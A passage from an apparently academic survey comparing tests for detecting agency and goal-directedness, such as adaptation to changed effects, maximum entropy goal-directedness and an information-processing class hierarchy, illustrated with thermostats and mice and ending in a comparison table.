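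The boundary of someone using a stick may or may not include the stick, and the boundary of a learning program may contain its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the modeller includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. If the mouse's graph left out the cheese, their procedure would label the mouse's position as what the mouse values. A fixed policy counts as adaptive if only its output has to change, but not if the policy itself has to change. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C could have the goal of doing that, and a reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour.

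The argument about goals is the easiest to answer. A reward of zero is consistent with everything a mouse does but predicts none of it, so its MEG is zero. Abel and colleagues could reply that preferring goals with predictive power is itself a choice of frame. But that choice is hardly arbitrary for someone who needs to predict what a system will do, and they themselves suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be a principle for choosing frames. The argument about boundaries is stronger, since Critch's measures showed no leaks in three different labellings of the same thermostat. Abel and colleagues describe their case as philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work.

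The result of the adaptation test depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables and interventions, but it isn't a matter of taste. Two experimenters who choose the same frame should get the same result, just as two people who measure a car's speed against the road should agree.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject frame-dependence because it makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They also distrust tests based on behaviour alone, since the best poker player at a table can lose because of bad cards. Instead, they classify systems by how they turn an input I into an output R, with random error ε:

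- Class I systems have no memory and only scale or shift the input, so R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where α doesn't depend on the input.
- Class II systems can have memory and transform the input in ways that lose information, but the transformation T is fixed, so R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t).
- Class III systems change their own transformation as a result of their past activity.

Kagan and colleagues propose that only Class III systems can be agents, but they don't claim that all Class III systems are. This criterion doesn't require naming a goal, and it would exclude rocks, simple thermostats and repeaters.

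The classification still depends on choices. Kagan and colleagues place on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although bang-bang control also means switching fully on or off. By their definition, someone who knows how a Class I system works can recover its input from its output, apart from noise. That isn't possible with an on/off thermostat, because it turns the heating on at both 12°C and 15°C.

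The line between Class II and Class III is just as hard to draw. Suppose a thermostat lowers its switching temperature by half a degree whenever the room overshoots. It can be described as having a rule that changes with experience, which suggests Class III, or a fixed rule that uses both the room temperature and a stored switching temperature, which suggests Class II. Choosing between these descriptions means deciding which stored numbers belong to the rule, much as Kenton and colleagues' method requires someone to decide which variables are mechanisms. Kagan and colleagues' condition therefore still depends on a frame, although it could be useful once researchers agree on one.

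The tests also differ in what an investigator must supply and in how they treat the boundary.

| Test | Causal graph | Interventions | Stated goal | Internal access | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation to changed effects | Recovers it from chosen variables | Many, including on mechanisms | No, but the variables must include the goal or a step towards it | No | Finds decisions and utilities, but no interior |
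| Return to a target set | No | Disturbances of the state | A set of target states | No | Doesn't separate agent from environment |
| Agent or device | No, but needs a model of the environment | No | A list of possible goals | No | Presupposes it |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | A graph, or an environment to run policies in | Running different policies | A utility function or target variables | No | Presupposes it |
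| Comparison with known abilities | No | Controlled tasks | The task | No | Presupposes it |
| Classifier on internal activity | No | No | No, but needs labelled training examples | Yes | Presupposes it |
| Information-processing class | No | Varied inputs | No | Yes | Presupposes it |
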